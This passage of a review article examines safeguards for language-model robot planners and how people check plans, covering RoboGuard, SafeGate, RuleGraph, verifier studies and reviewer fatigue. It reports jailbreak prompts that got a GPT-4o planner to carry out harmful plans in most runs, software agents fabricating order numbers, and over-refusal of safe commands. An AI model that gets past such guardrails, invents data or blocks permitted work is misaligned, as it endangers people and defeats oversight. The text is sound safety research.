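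With five tries per requirement, GPT 5.2 produced at least one correct formula for 93 percent of requirements. Someone still has to pick out the correct one, and Newcomb and Ochoa note that this probably takes some knowledge of temporal logic. How often the model repeats a formula is a poor guide to whether it is correct. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model on the first try, but its formulas varied the most in form, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways. Software can test whether two formulas are equivalent, so it can at least group the candidates by meaning before anyone chooses.

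Bayat and colleagues bring the user back in at this point to check an English translation of the formula. An ordinary program produces the translation with fixed rules, so that □*p*, another way to write G *p*, becomes "always *p* holds". Once the user confirms the sentence, the software builds a controller that satisfies the formula, so the user approves the specification and never has to read the plan. However, the models made more mistakes as the formulas grew more complex, and complex formulas also produce the sentences that are hardest for a user to check.

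## Experiments with dangerous and incomplete commands

A checker that compares a plan with its instruction will approve a plan that carries out a harmful order. If someone tells a robot to park in front of a fire exit, the plan "drive to the fire exit and stop" matches the instruction perfectly. Other orders leave out vital information. Obi and colleagues used a request for "the bottle from the fridge". "Fetching" the bottle is harmless if it holds water and the recipient is an adult, but could be fatal if it holds cleaning fluid and the recipient is two years old.

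People can stop such plans by writing general safety rules in advance, or a language model can check each command for hazards that no rule covers.

### Turning general rules into constraints

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which started from three general rules in the experiments: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. Software can't check a plan against such rules directly, because "harm someone" is not a named robot skill that would appear in the plan. RoboGuard therefore translates the rules into constraints involving the people and objects in the current scene, and checks the plan against those.

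A language model does the translation. It receives the rules, a list of the robot's skills and a map of rooms, objects and people, but not the user's instruction, so a hostile user has no direct way to influence it. For each rule it writes a short reason and an LTL constraint. In a scene with a person, a drill and a doorway, it produced this formula:

G ¬go to(person) ∧ G ¬inspect(drill) ∧ G(go to(doorway) → F ¬go to(doorway))

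According to the model's written explanation, the last part means that the robot must leave the doorway immediately to avoid blocking it. The formula is weaker, because F allows any delay. It also refers only to actions, so a plan in which the robot drives to the doorway and then inspects a chair from there satisfies the formula even though the robot is still in the way. The first part may be too strong, since a robot that can never go to a person can't hand anyone a parcel.

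The second stage is control synthesis, which means computing behaviour that satisfies a specification. Its stated aim is to keep the robot within the constraints while departing as little as possible from what the user asked for. The published algorithm is cruder than that, running the plan through an automaton built from the constraints and returning the plan unchanged if it passes. If the plan fails, the algorithm returns only the constraints. These specify what the robot must avoid but include no task, so the result amounts to a refusal for the user.

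### RoboGuard against hostile prompts

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot whose planner used GPT-4o. They chose seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, and worded each in ten ways. They tested each wording in three simulated environments, for a total of 210 runs for each type of prompt.

The unguarded planner complied only 1.25 percent of the time when the researchers gave the harmful order directly. Derner's small models also refused nearly all unsafe instructions, so a guardrail has few unsafe plans left to block when the request is openly harmful. The researchers then used hostile prompts to get past the planner's refusals. With the most effective of these, the unguarded robot executed unsafe plans in 92.3 percent of runs, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3 percent. The rate rose to 5.2 percent when the attacker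 could see RoboGuard's internal state.

On a physical robot, all 35 hostile orders succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. By the usual calculation, RoboGuard could still let through about 8 percent of such orders. It also allowed every safe task, but these came from only ten requests, too few to rule out that it wrongly refuses a quarter of safe requests.

The quality of the constraints made a large difference. In one set of environments, hostile prompts succeeded 4.3 percent of the time against the full system and 12.8 percent of the time when the model wrote its formulas without first reasoning about each rule. The second stage enforces whatever formula it receives, so Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the extra failures to worse formulas.

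RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. In one physical test, the robot was ordered to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so no constraint applied and the robot was free to explore. Once the robot's sensors detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the next plan.

### SafeGate's hazard analysis

SafeGate, which Obi and colleagues published in April 2026, first checks the command itself for hazards. One command in their paper is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter".

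A language model examines the command three times: by itself, then with a description of the scene, then with whatever is known about the user. Each time it looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangerous consequences after the task is over. It also lists missing information. For the coffee, it might report a preventable risk of burns and note that the daughter's age is unknown.

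The software then matches each hazard to a template in a library. People wrote these templates, drawing on ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. Each template contains conditions that should prevent one kind of hazard. A fixed rule then works down this list and stops at the first entry that applies:

1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone.
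2. Defer if it is unclear whether a severe hazard is preventable.
3. Defer if a hazard has no template.
4. Defer if critical information is missing.
5. Defer if the model is unsure about a critical hazard.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

If the model marked the daughter's age as critical, that would trigger the fourth entry. The robot would ask how old she is, and the analysis could run again with the answer.

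When SafeGate authorises a command, it combines the matching templates into a contract that lists conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before a particular action, and conditions that must never arise. For the coffee, these conditions might be that the cup stays upright, that the daughter is sitting down before the robot hands it to her, and that nobody steps into the robot's path.

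The planner receives the contract and writes a plan. SafeGate then uses Z3, an SMT solver, to check the plan against the contract. An SMT solver determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. The check covers the predicted state after every step, as in the table for the hospital errand. If the planner can't repair a failing plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command. During execution, a runtime monitor checks the contract again and halts the robot after any violation. Halting helps only if the robot can stop safely.

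Although the decision rule is fixed, most of its inputs come from a language model. If the model fails to identify the risk of burns or the missing age, the rule reaches the last entry and authorises the command. An unpreventable hazard of moderate severity doesn't trigger the first entry, so whoever sets the threshold for a "severe" hazard decides which risks are acceptable.

### Results on 230 commands

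Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with RoboGuard, with a planner called SELP, and with two language models working alone. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (*SELP*, 2025) designed that planner to follow complicated instructions. It has a language model translate each command into LTL 200 times, groups the equivalent formulas, and keeps the largest group. On drone tasks, this method raised translation accuracy from 88 to 98 percent. As it writes the plan, SELP blocks any step that would make the formula impossible to satisfy.

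SELP's plans met their specifications in 95 percent of drone tasks and 94 percent of tabletop tasks, compared with 38 and 31 percent for GPT-4 alone. Wu and colleagues call this the safety rate, but they define safety as compliance with the user's command, so a plan that carries out a dangerous order exactly would count as safe.

The benchmark contained commands for assistance, navigation and handling objects. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o. SELP and RoboGuard had no option to defer.

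| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Safe commands deferred | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 79.5% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | – | – |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | – | – |

The percentages are based on 83 safe, 100 unsafe and 46 ambiguous commands. GPT-4o alone also stopped every unsafe command, so the measured benefit of SafeGate's additional components was fewer interruptions of safe commands. GPT-4o alone would have asked a person about nearly half of the safe commands, so it would do little to replace human confirmation.

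Derner's penalties allow a rough overall comparison. On the safe and unsafe commands, the penalties for mistakes and questions total 20 for SafeGate, 62 for GPT-4o, 568 for SELP and 864 for RoboGuard. These totals leave out the 46 ambiguous commands, where SafeGate did much worse than GPT-4o. SafeGate decided 33 of them without asking, while GPT-4o did so for only four. Obi and colleagues do not report how many of the 33 SafeGate authorised, but if three of them were carried out and caused harm, they would add 60 to its total.

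A further test used 30 hazardous household scenarios in simulation. In ten, harmless elements became dangerous in combination. Another ten left out critical information, and the last ten ended with the home in a dangerous state after the robot had finished. SafeGate authorised none of the 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. A system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score, so this test shows only that SafeGate can recognise reasons to stop. Evidence that it can also let safe commands through comes from the larger benchmark.

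### Why RoboGuard did well in one study and badly in the other

RoboGuard let through about 2 percent of unsafe plans in its designers' tests, 39 percent of unsafe commands in Obi and colleagues' benchmark, and 93 percent of their simulated scenarios. The rates probably differ mainly because the tests involved different kinds of danger. An order to hit a person or enter a forbidden zone conflicts directly with one of RoboGuard's rules, so once the person or zone is on the map, it is obvious which constraint the language model should write.

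RoboGuard authorised all ten scenarios with missing information. An order to fetch a bottle with unknown contents, for example, does not conflict with any rule. The map might record a bottle and a person, but not that the bottle is dangerous, so there is no obvious constraint to write. RoboGuard also authorised all ten scenarios in which the danger came later. "Do not physically harm anyone" covers those cases in principle, but the model would have to foresee, for example, that someone will trip over a box an hour later.

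RoboGuard also refused a quarter of the safe commands. Constraints such as "never go to the person" may partly explain this, because many commands for an assistive robot involve approaching someone.

The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to both older systems. Obi and colleagues tested whether each system would accept a command, whereas RoboGuard checks finished plans against a detailed map. SELP's published method has no step for refusing harmful commands, so the way Obi and colleagues set it up probably explains why it stopped 74 unsafe ones. It also stopped nine of the ten scenarios with dangerous after-effects, although nothing in its design checks for them.

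### How much SafeGate's zero establishes

By the 3/*n* rule, a system that authorised no unsafe commands in 100 trials could still have a true unsafe authorisation rate of about 3 percent. If a fleet of robots using it received 10,000 commands a day and 1 percent were unsafe, the system could authorise up to three unsafe commands a day.

Even that bound applies only to commands like those in the benchmark. Obi and colleagues built the benchmark and wrote the first version of the hazard library, so they may have thought of the same hazards for both. A home with an oxygen supply or a pet snake could have hazards that appear in neither. A benchmark from an independent team would be much better evidence.

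The 230 commands tested only the stages up to the decision to authorise, defer or reject. Obi and colleagues also ran the complete system on a physical robot and judged the contracts and the monitor useful, but they give no error rates for either. The zero in the table therefore does not measure whether SafeGate's plans stay safe after authorisation.

SafeGate also relies on people when it detects a hazard that has no template. It stops and prompts the user to create one, because answering a question about the command would not give the software a condition to enforce. This is a sensible default, but it requires ordinary users to write a safety specification. A user may know the home well and still write a condition that is too weak. A manufacturer could have trained staff write the templates instead, though the robot would then have to wait for them.

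### The cost of blocking

Stopping a plan leaves the user's task undone, so it should not automatically count as a success. For software agents, *Look Before You Leap* (2026) recommends setting a minimum level of safety and then choosing the threshold that lets through as many correct actions as possible.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after a verifier blocks an agent's action. Their software agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop, and had to follow rules such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. The verifier ran on the same language model as the agent and checked each proposed action. If it rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try again.

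This is the study that Dantas and colleagues cite for 94 percent of unsafe actions blocked but, in most settings, under 5 percent of tasks completed safely and correctly. The 94 percent comes from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the shop tasks. The verifier did not cause the low completion rate, because the agents rarely completed a task safely without it either:

| Model and tasks | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier | Completed safely or unsafely, with verifier |
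|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 5.5% |

The verifier turned few unsafe successes into safe ones. After nearly 85 percent of interventions, the agent failed to find an acceptable alternative. Adding planning and verification also made the agents process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

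The most common violation was using a customer or order number that the agent had made up. An audit found this in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. That figure is hard to reconcile with a verifier that intercepts 94 percent of unsafe actions, unless the two percentages measure different things. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that only reads text has trouble determining where a number came from. They suggest using an ordinary program that accepts a number only if an earlier database result contains it. A robot could use a similar check to confirm that its sensors detected every object in its plan.

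If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the software carried out the third one anyway so that the test could continue. This happened in only 28 runs, so it hardly affected the results, but a physical robot should stop instead of carrying out a rejected action.

Both models in the study are small, and larger ones may recover better. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because no one has replicated it. It is still a good reason to measure safe completion as well as blocked actions when testing a robot.

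### Completing only the safe part

One way to block fewer harmless actions is to refuse only the harmful part of a command. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. Refusing the whole command would leave the mitt where it was, although moving it is harmless.

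RuleGraph begins with six general principles, such as keeping exits clear. A language model, which isn't given the command, turns these principles into specific rules for the objects in the scene. The system then splits the command into parts and judges each in the context of the whole, because actions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. It derives a safe goal from the acceptable parts, or refuses the command if no safe goal remains.

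The planning stage uses a graph in which each relevant rule starts with its own node. At each node, a language model writes a plan to reach the safe goal while obeying that node's rule. A simulator checks that the robot can physically carry out the steps, and a separate judge checks that the plan obeys the rule. The software then merges the nodes in pairs, and the plan at each merged node must obey both sets of rules. With eight rules, it takes at most three rounds of merging to reach a single plan that must satisfy all eight. The judge sees the plan but not the planner's explanation, so a persuasive explanation can't lead it to approve an unsafe action.

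Taheri and colleagues tested the systems on 97 long commands, most of which mixed legitimate requests with a harmful one. To handle a mixed command correctly, a system had to complete every legitimate part and leave out the harmful part.

| System | Harmful outcome in plan | Command handled correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planner without safeguards | 100% | 0% |
| One plan, judged as a whole | 14.4% | 18.6% |
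| RoboGuard | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan, an earlier system by Obi and colleagues | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph with a single node for all rules | 2.1% | 67.0% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 83.5% |

Most of the improvement remains when a single node handles all the rules. Splitting up the command and deriving a safe goal therefore seem to matter more than the graph, although the graph still added 16.5 percentage points. RuleGraph completed all 40 purely safe commands in one test set, so it did not avoid harm by refusing everything. On the 70 harmful commands from RoboGuard's benchmark, it allowed no harmful outcomes and handled 98.6 percent correctly.

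In these tests, every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard passed because the language model had written a wrong formula. For the oven, the danger was leaving it on, but the model wrote G ¬switch off(oven), which forbids the robot to turn it off, and the automaton enforced that formula correctly.

RuleGraph has a language model judge the rules directly instead of using such formulas, so its approvals are not proofs. It had no harmful outcomes in 97 commands, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, and Taheri and colleagues wrote the mixed commands themselves. All the systems in the main comparison ran on GPT-4o, so the model may have missed the same hazards at several of RuleGraph's stages.

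Partial completion can also create new dangers. Suppose someone says, "Bring me the ladder and hold it while I climb." If the robot judges that holding the ladder is unsafe and only brings it, the person may climb without support. RuleGraph checks the remaining goal for hazards and might catch this, but the robot should still tell the user which part it will leave out before it starts.

### Replanning after a failed check

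If the goal is acceptable but the plan breaks a rule, the robot may only need a different plan. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) describes a system that explains each violation to the planner and asks for a complete new plan. The system uses Z3 to check conditions on individual steps and Spot to check conditions on their order.

In one navigation problem, a driver starting in city A has to reach F and G, and must visit C and D before G. The planner's first route is A, B, C, B, F, G. SafePilot rejects it because it never visits D, and reports the broken constraint. The revised route is A, B, C, B, A, E, D, E, A, B, F, G, which satisfies the constraint in 11 moves. Visiting D before C would have taken only nine moves, but SafePilot doesn't check whether a route is efficient.

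For tasks the language model is likely to find difficult, SafePilot divides the goal into smaller goals, plans for each, and verifies the combined plan. If it gets stuck on one part, it can go back and change an earlier part.

Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot on 50 problems that involved stacking 5 to 13 blocks and 50 navigation problems with 7 to 15 cities. In the block tests, the planner had up to 20 attempts, and with only one it almost never produced a valid plan for the larger problems. Explaining the violation worked better than only reporting that the plan was invalid, and dividing up difficult tasks improved the results further. SafePilot still solved fewer problems as the number of blocks grew. It can guarantee that any plan it returns satisfies the formulas, but it may not return one.

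SafePilot's guarantee also depends on an expert approving the translated formulas, as in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. The expert does this only once for a given task and set of constraints, however many plans the model then generates. SafePilot enforces those constraints but does not check for harmful commands.

A planner that breaks fewer rules needs fewer attempts. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on plans that a validation program had confirmed, then used formal checks to reward safe plans during further training. They report that combining such a model with SafePilot guarantees safety and makes planning much more efficient. Safety again means obeying the constraints people have encoded, such as never overloading a ferry.

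*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) uses feedback to correct both the plan and the specification. A language model writes a plan and a set of timed constraints, and software searches for definite contradictions between them. With GPT-5, the system completed the original missions in 87.9 percent of cases across seven scenarios. As in *As You Wish*, the comparison cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes in both the plan and the constraints.

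## Experiments on people who check plans

SafePilot and *Plug in the Safety Chip* rely on an expert to approve translated formulas, and ordinary confirmation relies on a user or operator to approve the plan itself. Both assume that people can recognise a bad formula or a bad plan. Researchers have tested this assumption with formulas, with plans in plain English, and with software that helps the person decide.

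### Judging what a formula allows

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults whether a set of constraints would keep a simulated agent out of harm and let it finish its task. The task was a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding stationary red opponents. The constraints were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that adds time limits and measurements. For example, F[0,20](*x* > 5) means that the agent's *x* coordinate exceeds 5 at some point in the first 20 time steps.

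Each participant judged 30 cases and chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the constraints wins (the specification is valid), no plan can obey them, or some plan that obeys them loses. Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33 percent. Answering "valid" every time would score about 50 percent, because half of the specifications were valid, but it would also approve every faulty one.

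The participants also leaned towards approval. They accepted valid specifications more often than they rejected them, and did the same with specifications that allowed blue to lose. A plan checker with this tendency would accept some faulty plans.

Siu and colleagues presented the constraints as formulas, indented English text, or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty.

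Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 participants who knew the subject well. Those 13 were also very confident whether their answers were right or wrong, so an expert's confidence in approving a plan would not help anyone judge whether the approval was correct.

Claims that people can understand temporal logic had gone largely untested. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made such claims about formal specifications, and none had tried the specifications on anyone except their authors.

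### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a speaker at a robotics talk made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience pointed it out. They tested students taking a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. When translating formulas into English, the students made mistakes in 23 to 24 percent of their answers and the researchers in 15 percent. Writing formulas from English was harder, with error rates of 47 percent for students and 28 percent for researchers.

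Several of the mistakes came up repeatedly. The formulas below apply them to the hospital robot that carries a box from the dock to a ward:

| Formula | What it requires | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| ¬ward U carrying | The robot stays out of the ward until it picks up the box, and it does pick it up | The robot may never pick up the box |
| ¬ward U carrying | The same | The robot must be in the ward when it picks up the box |
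| carrying → ¬kitchen | If the robot is carrying the box in the first state, it is not in the kitchen in that state | The robot never takes the box through the kitchen |
| G(carrying → ¬kitchen) | The robot is never in the kitchen while carrying the box | If the robot is carrying the box, it must be out of the kitchen in the next state |

Half of one group of 57 students and 9 of another group of 11 made the first misreading. The missing G in the third row is especially dangerous for plan verification. Leaving out a G was the most common error in writing formulas, and many readers read formulas without a G as if they had one. If a writer forgets the G and the reviewer mentally adds it, the formula looks right to both. The model checker then applies the rule only in the charging bay, where the robot carries nothing, and approves a plan that goes through the kitchen.

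Language models make similar mistakes. In Newcomb and Ochoa's tests, the best model got 17 percent of its translations wrong, compared with 28 percent for Greenman's researchers. These results undermine the idea that a formula is safe because an expert wrote it, but they don't show that the model is better, because the requirements were different.

### Drawing the robot's path before answering

In *STL* (2024), a follow-up with the same short title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they worked through examples. They gave 55 people a similar game and asked each to judge ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group just answered. The other two groups first had to draw paths that obeyed the constraints, either three winning paths to call a specification valid or one losing path to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, software also rejected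 any path that broke the constraints.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time without significantly improving accuracy. Each group had only 13 to 15 people after exclusions, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. With two possible answers, guessing would score 50 percent, so these results are not directly comparable with Siu's 45 percent. Hurley and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the tendency to approve may depend on how researchers ask the question.

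The paths people drew help explain why they wrongly approved invalid specifications. These paths usually obeyed the constraints. People understood what the constraints allowed and found ways to win, but missed that the robot could also obey the constraints and lose. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This amounts to searching for a counterexample, which a model checker does exhaustively.

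These experiments are strong evidence against asking ordinary users to approve formulas, but weaker evidence about human confirmation in general. Participants read formulas, or direct translations of them, about a game they had just learned. They saw no simulation of the robot's behaviour and could not draw on experience of a real workplace. They also had to consider every plan that the constraints allowed, while a nurse who confirms an errand considers only one. Greenman's students did better when they had to decide whether one sequence of states satisfied a formula, a task closer to the nurse's. In one round, 64 of their 513 answers, or 12 percent, showed a misreading.

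### Plausible plans in plain English

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested people on plans they could read easily. The 248 participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday computer tasks. The assistant wrote a plan in English, and participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. Some could edit the plan first, and some could correct the assistant as it carried out each step.

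The results for people who could not edit the plans measure their judgment most clearly, because everyone saw the same six plans. The last column gives the success rate when the assistant ran the plan without human involvement.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted it | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
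| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | Correct | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 87 percent of the flawed plans and 87 percent of the correct ones, so their judgment did not help tell the two apart.

Some of that trust was reasonable, since the flawed credit card plan usually worked anyway. But the currency plan never worked. It put two trades into one step, and the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a trade. The tutorial had explained this rule, but most people still missed the problem. A simple program that checks whether plans are well formed might have caught it.

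Editing also made some correct plans worse. The alarm task succeeded in 89 to 95 percent of cases when people left the plan alone, but in only 75 to 82 percent when they could edit it. However, editing raised the currency plan's success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. People were more useful when they could see a concrete result. The plan for the trip was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct the itinerary during execution raised the success rate from about 6 percent to 23 percent.

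The participants were paid online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. People might read more carefully if their own money or safety were at stake. Even so, a plan in plain English can be hard to check despite being easy to read.

### Helping people check their own rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) combined a planner based on GPT-4 with a model checker that ordinary people could use. The user describes a task, and the software extracts rules from the description, translates them into formal logic, and translates them back into English for the user to correct. The user can then use a slider to set how strict each rule is. The model checker tests the plan and reports any broken rules to the user and the planner.

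Twelve people tried the full system and versions with parts removed. Their tasks included cooking for a dinner party and escorting quarrelling relatives through a hospital without leaving certain pairs alone together. They rated the full system significantly higher than the language model alone on results, usefulness and satisfaction. These ratings are opinions from a small group, and Lee and colleagues did not measure how many faulty plans the users caught.

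The most informative result came from a version that didn't let users correct the translated rules. Five of the twelve people gave up after at most two attempts, because they could see that the rules misrepresented what they had asked for. Their task was much easier than that of Siu's participants, who had to judge constraints for an unfamiliar game. These users were comparing English sentences with their own wishes, about which they had information that the software lacked.

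With the sliders, participants could make a new kind of mistake by relaxing a safety rule. One participant chose 70 percent strictness, as a compromise, for the rule that nobody may move through the hospital without an escort. In the scenario, that rule was part of the hospital's safety protocol. A robot's user should be able to relax a preference, such as a delivery time, but not a safety rule that protects other people.

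### Automation bias, vigilance and approval fatigue

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) reviews research on why people who supervise automated systems miss mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, and it declines when a system seldom needs help. Approval fatigue occurs when people have to approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely.

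He and colleagues found that participants put high trust in flawed plans. Automation bias could explain this, but participants may simply have found the errors hard to spot. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have needed another group who saw the same plans but were told that a person had written them.

Hurley's experiment gives a rough measure of how often people disengage within a single paid session. Hurley and colleagues classed 4 of the 17 people who only had to answer as having given up, because they rushed through, compared with 1 of the 16 who drew paths and received feedback. The groups were small, and the researchers used different criteria for each.

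Good automatic checks make it harder for human reviewers to stay vigilant. The automatic checker described earlier lets through 5 bad plans and 931 good ones from every 1,000 written. A person who reviews the approved plans at a rate of 120 an hour will see a bad one about every hour and a half. If engineers improve the checker so that it lets through a tenth as many bad plans, the wait grows to about sixteen hours, or two working days. Mitchell and colleagues connect this problem to what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system can do alone, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

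The evidence on approval fatigue among users of AI agents includes users' own accounts of repetitive approval requests. These accounts are a good reason to take the problem seriously, but they cannot measure how many bad plans a tired reviewer of robot plans would miss.

### How often to ask for confirmation

Asking people to check less often should reduce fatigue, but a mistake that goes unnoticed for longer can take more work to fix. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off for software agents that carry out multi-step tasks. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When a result was wrong, people usually searched the agent's history for the first bad step, explained how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. In 5 of the 40 trials, participants missed an error.

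Zhou and colleagues then built a model that estimates how long each part of this process takes and places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time. Suppose step 2 of a ten-step task goes wrong. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. With a checkpoint after step 5, it has to redo only four. But every checkpoint takes the user's time, even when nothing is wrong.

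In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and each person tried both the model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent. They reduced the time by about 29 percent when the error came early but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. Of the participants, 81 percent preferred the checkpoints.

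All of these tasks were done on computers, where a mistake mainly wastes time. A robot that pours bleach into a drink can't fix the mistake by repeating the step. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. These checks would be much like the pauses in *LEASH*.

The model also assumes that the user's verdict at each checkpoint is correct, which wasn't always true in the paper's first study. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look carefully. The experiment shows that better timing can save effort, but not how well people would catch the rare mistakes of a reliable robot.

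### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, calculates what could happen if a reviewer's accuracy falls with each request. Turan scored 125 actions by coding agents for risk, and simulated a guard program that allows low-risk actions and sends the rest to a person. After *ℓ* reviews, the simulated person catches a dangerous action with probability

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

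where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60 percent of dangerous actions by the 45th, and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before tiring | Share sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed when the reviewer sees everything |
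|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking the reviewer about every action is less safe than asking about only some of them. Harmless requests use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones, so beyond a certain point, the mistakes caused by additional requests outweigh the extra dangers caught.

This is a simulation, not a study of people, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Unlike real people, who make mistakes from the start and take breaks, the simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue. About two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, a far higher share than a robot operator would normally see. The percentages therefore cannot be applied to robots, and Turan calls for a study that measures how real reviewers tire.

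The table also suggests that raising the reviewer's capacity could reduce misses, as an alternative to sending fewer requests. Raising capacity from 10 to 50 reduced misses by 30 percentage points, even when the reviewer saw every action. Choosing the best share of actions to review reduced them by 13 to 17 points. If real fatigue works at all like this, shorter shifts or more reviewers could help more than a better threshold.

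### Can a poor human check be worse than none?

A reviewer who can only stop plans cannot directly make a robot run more bad ones, since even approving every plan has the same result as having no reviewer. A poor check can still do harm if the reviewer can also change plans, because they may spoil good ones, as happened with the alarm task. Other people may also leave out a better safeguard because they believe the check works.

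The second kind of harm can be estimated with the same automatic checker, which lets through 5 bad plans in every 1,000. Adding a second language model whose misses had a correlation of 0.56 with the first checker's would reduce that to about 3. If the robot's owner instead hired a reviewer who distrusted 13 percent of plans, whether good or bad, as He's participants did, an average of 4.35 bad plans would still get through, and the reviewer would also stop about 120 good ones. The robot would therefore be less safe than with the second model, even though a person had reviewed every plan it carried out.

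False assurance can also affect the robot's users. A ward nurse who believes an operator has checked the route may not look up when the robot comes through the door. Human error also weakens the bound on failures for robots that ask for help, since every wrong answer from the helper adds to the possible failures.

This is a good argument against relying on an untested human check, but it doesn't show that human checks are useless. The 13 percent comes from online workers who read an assistant's plans for tasks that were not their own. A nurse may know that the main corridor is closed for cleaning or that the ward moved yesterday, and searching an outdated world model would reveal neither fact. VeriPlan's users could also tell when the software had misunderstood them.

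People can contribute this knowledge more reliably if software does the searching. In the capture-the-flag experiments, the hard part was finding a losing path among all those the constraints allowed. Recognising a loss is much easier once someone points to it. Siu and colleagues therefore suggest showing example runs alongside a specification, or asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software find runs that only just satisfy the constraints and show them to the reviewer.

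For the hospital robot, this could mean a map that shows where the box will end up. A nurse who would not notice what is missing from the formula F(box at ward) could easily see on the map that the box is in front of the emergency exit. The software could also show what the robot will do if the corridor is blocked, and ask whether waiting there with the dressings is acceptable.

Smaller decisions also take less time. In Zhou's experiment, the average confirmation was 38 percent faster with intermediate checkpoints, because people had to consider only the most recent steps. Mitchell and colleagues recommend further support, including deliberate pauses at important moments, interfaces that help people regain an overview, and regular rotation of reviewers. These proposals are sensible, but researchers still need to test whether they reduce false acceptances of robot plans.

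An organisation can run part of that test itself by mixing known bad plans into a reviewer's normal work, while blocking the robot from carrying them out. If the reviewer catches 30 of them in a row, the upper bound on the miss rate for plans of that kind is about 10 percent by the 3/*n* rule. At 120 plans an hour, with one planted in every hundred, this takes 25 hours of reviewing. The planted plans should be spread across whole shifts, because a reviewer who catches every one in the morning may miss many by late afternoon.

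## Records from robots in service

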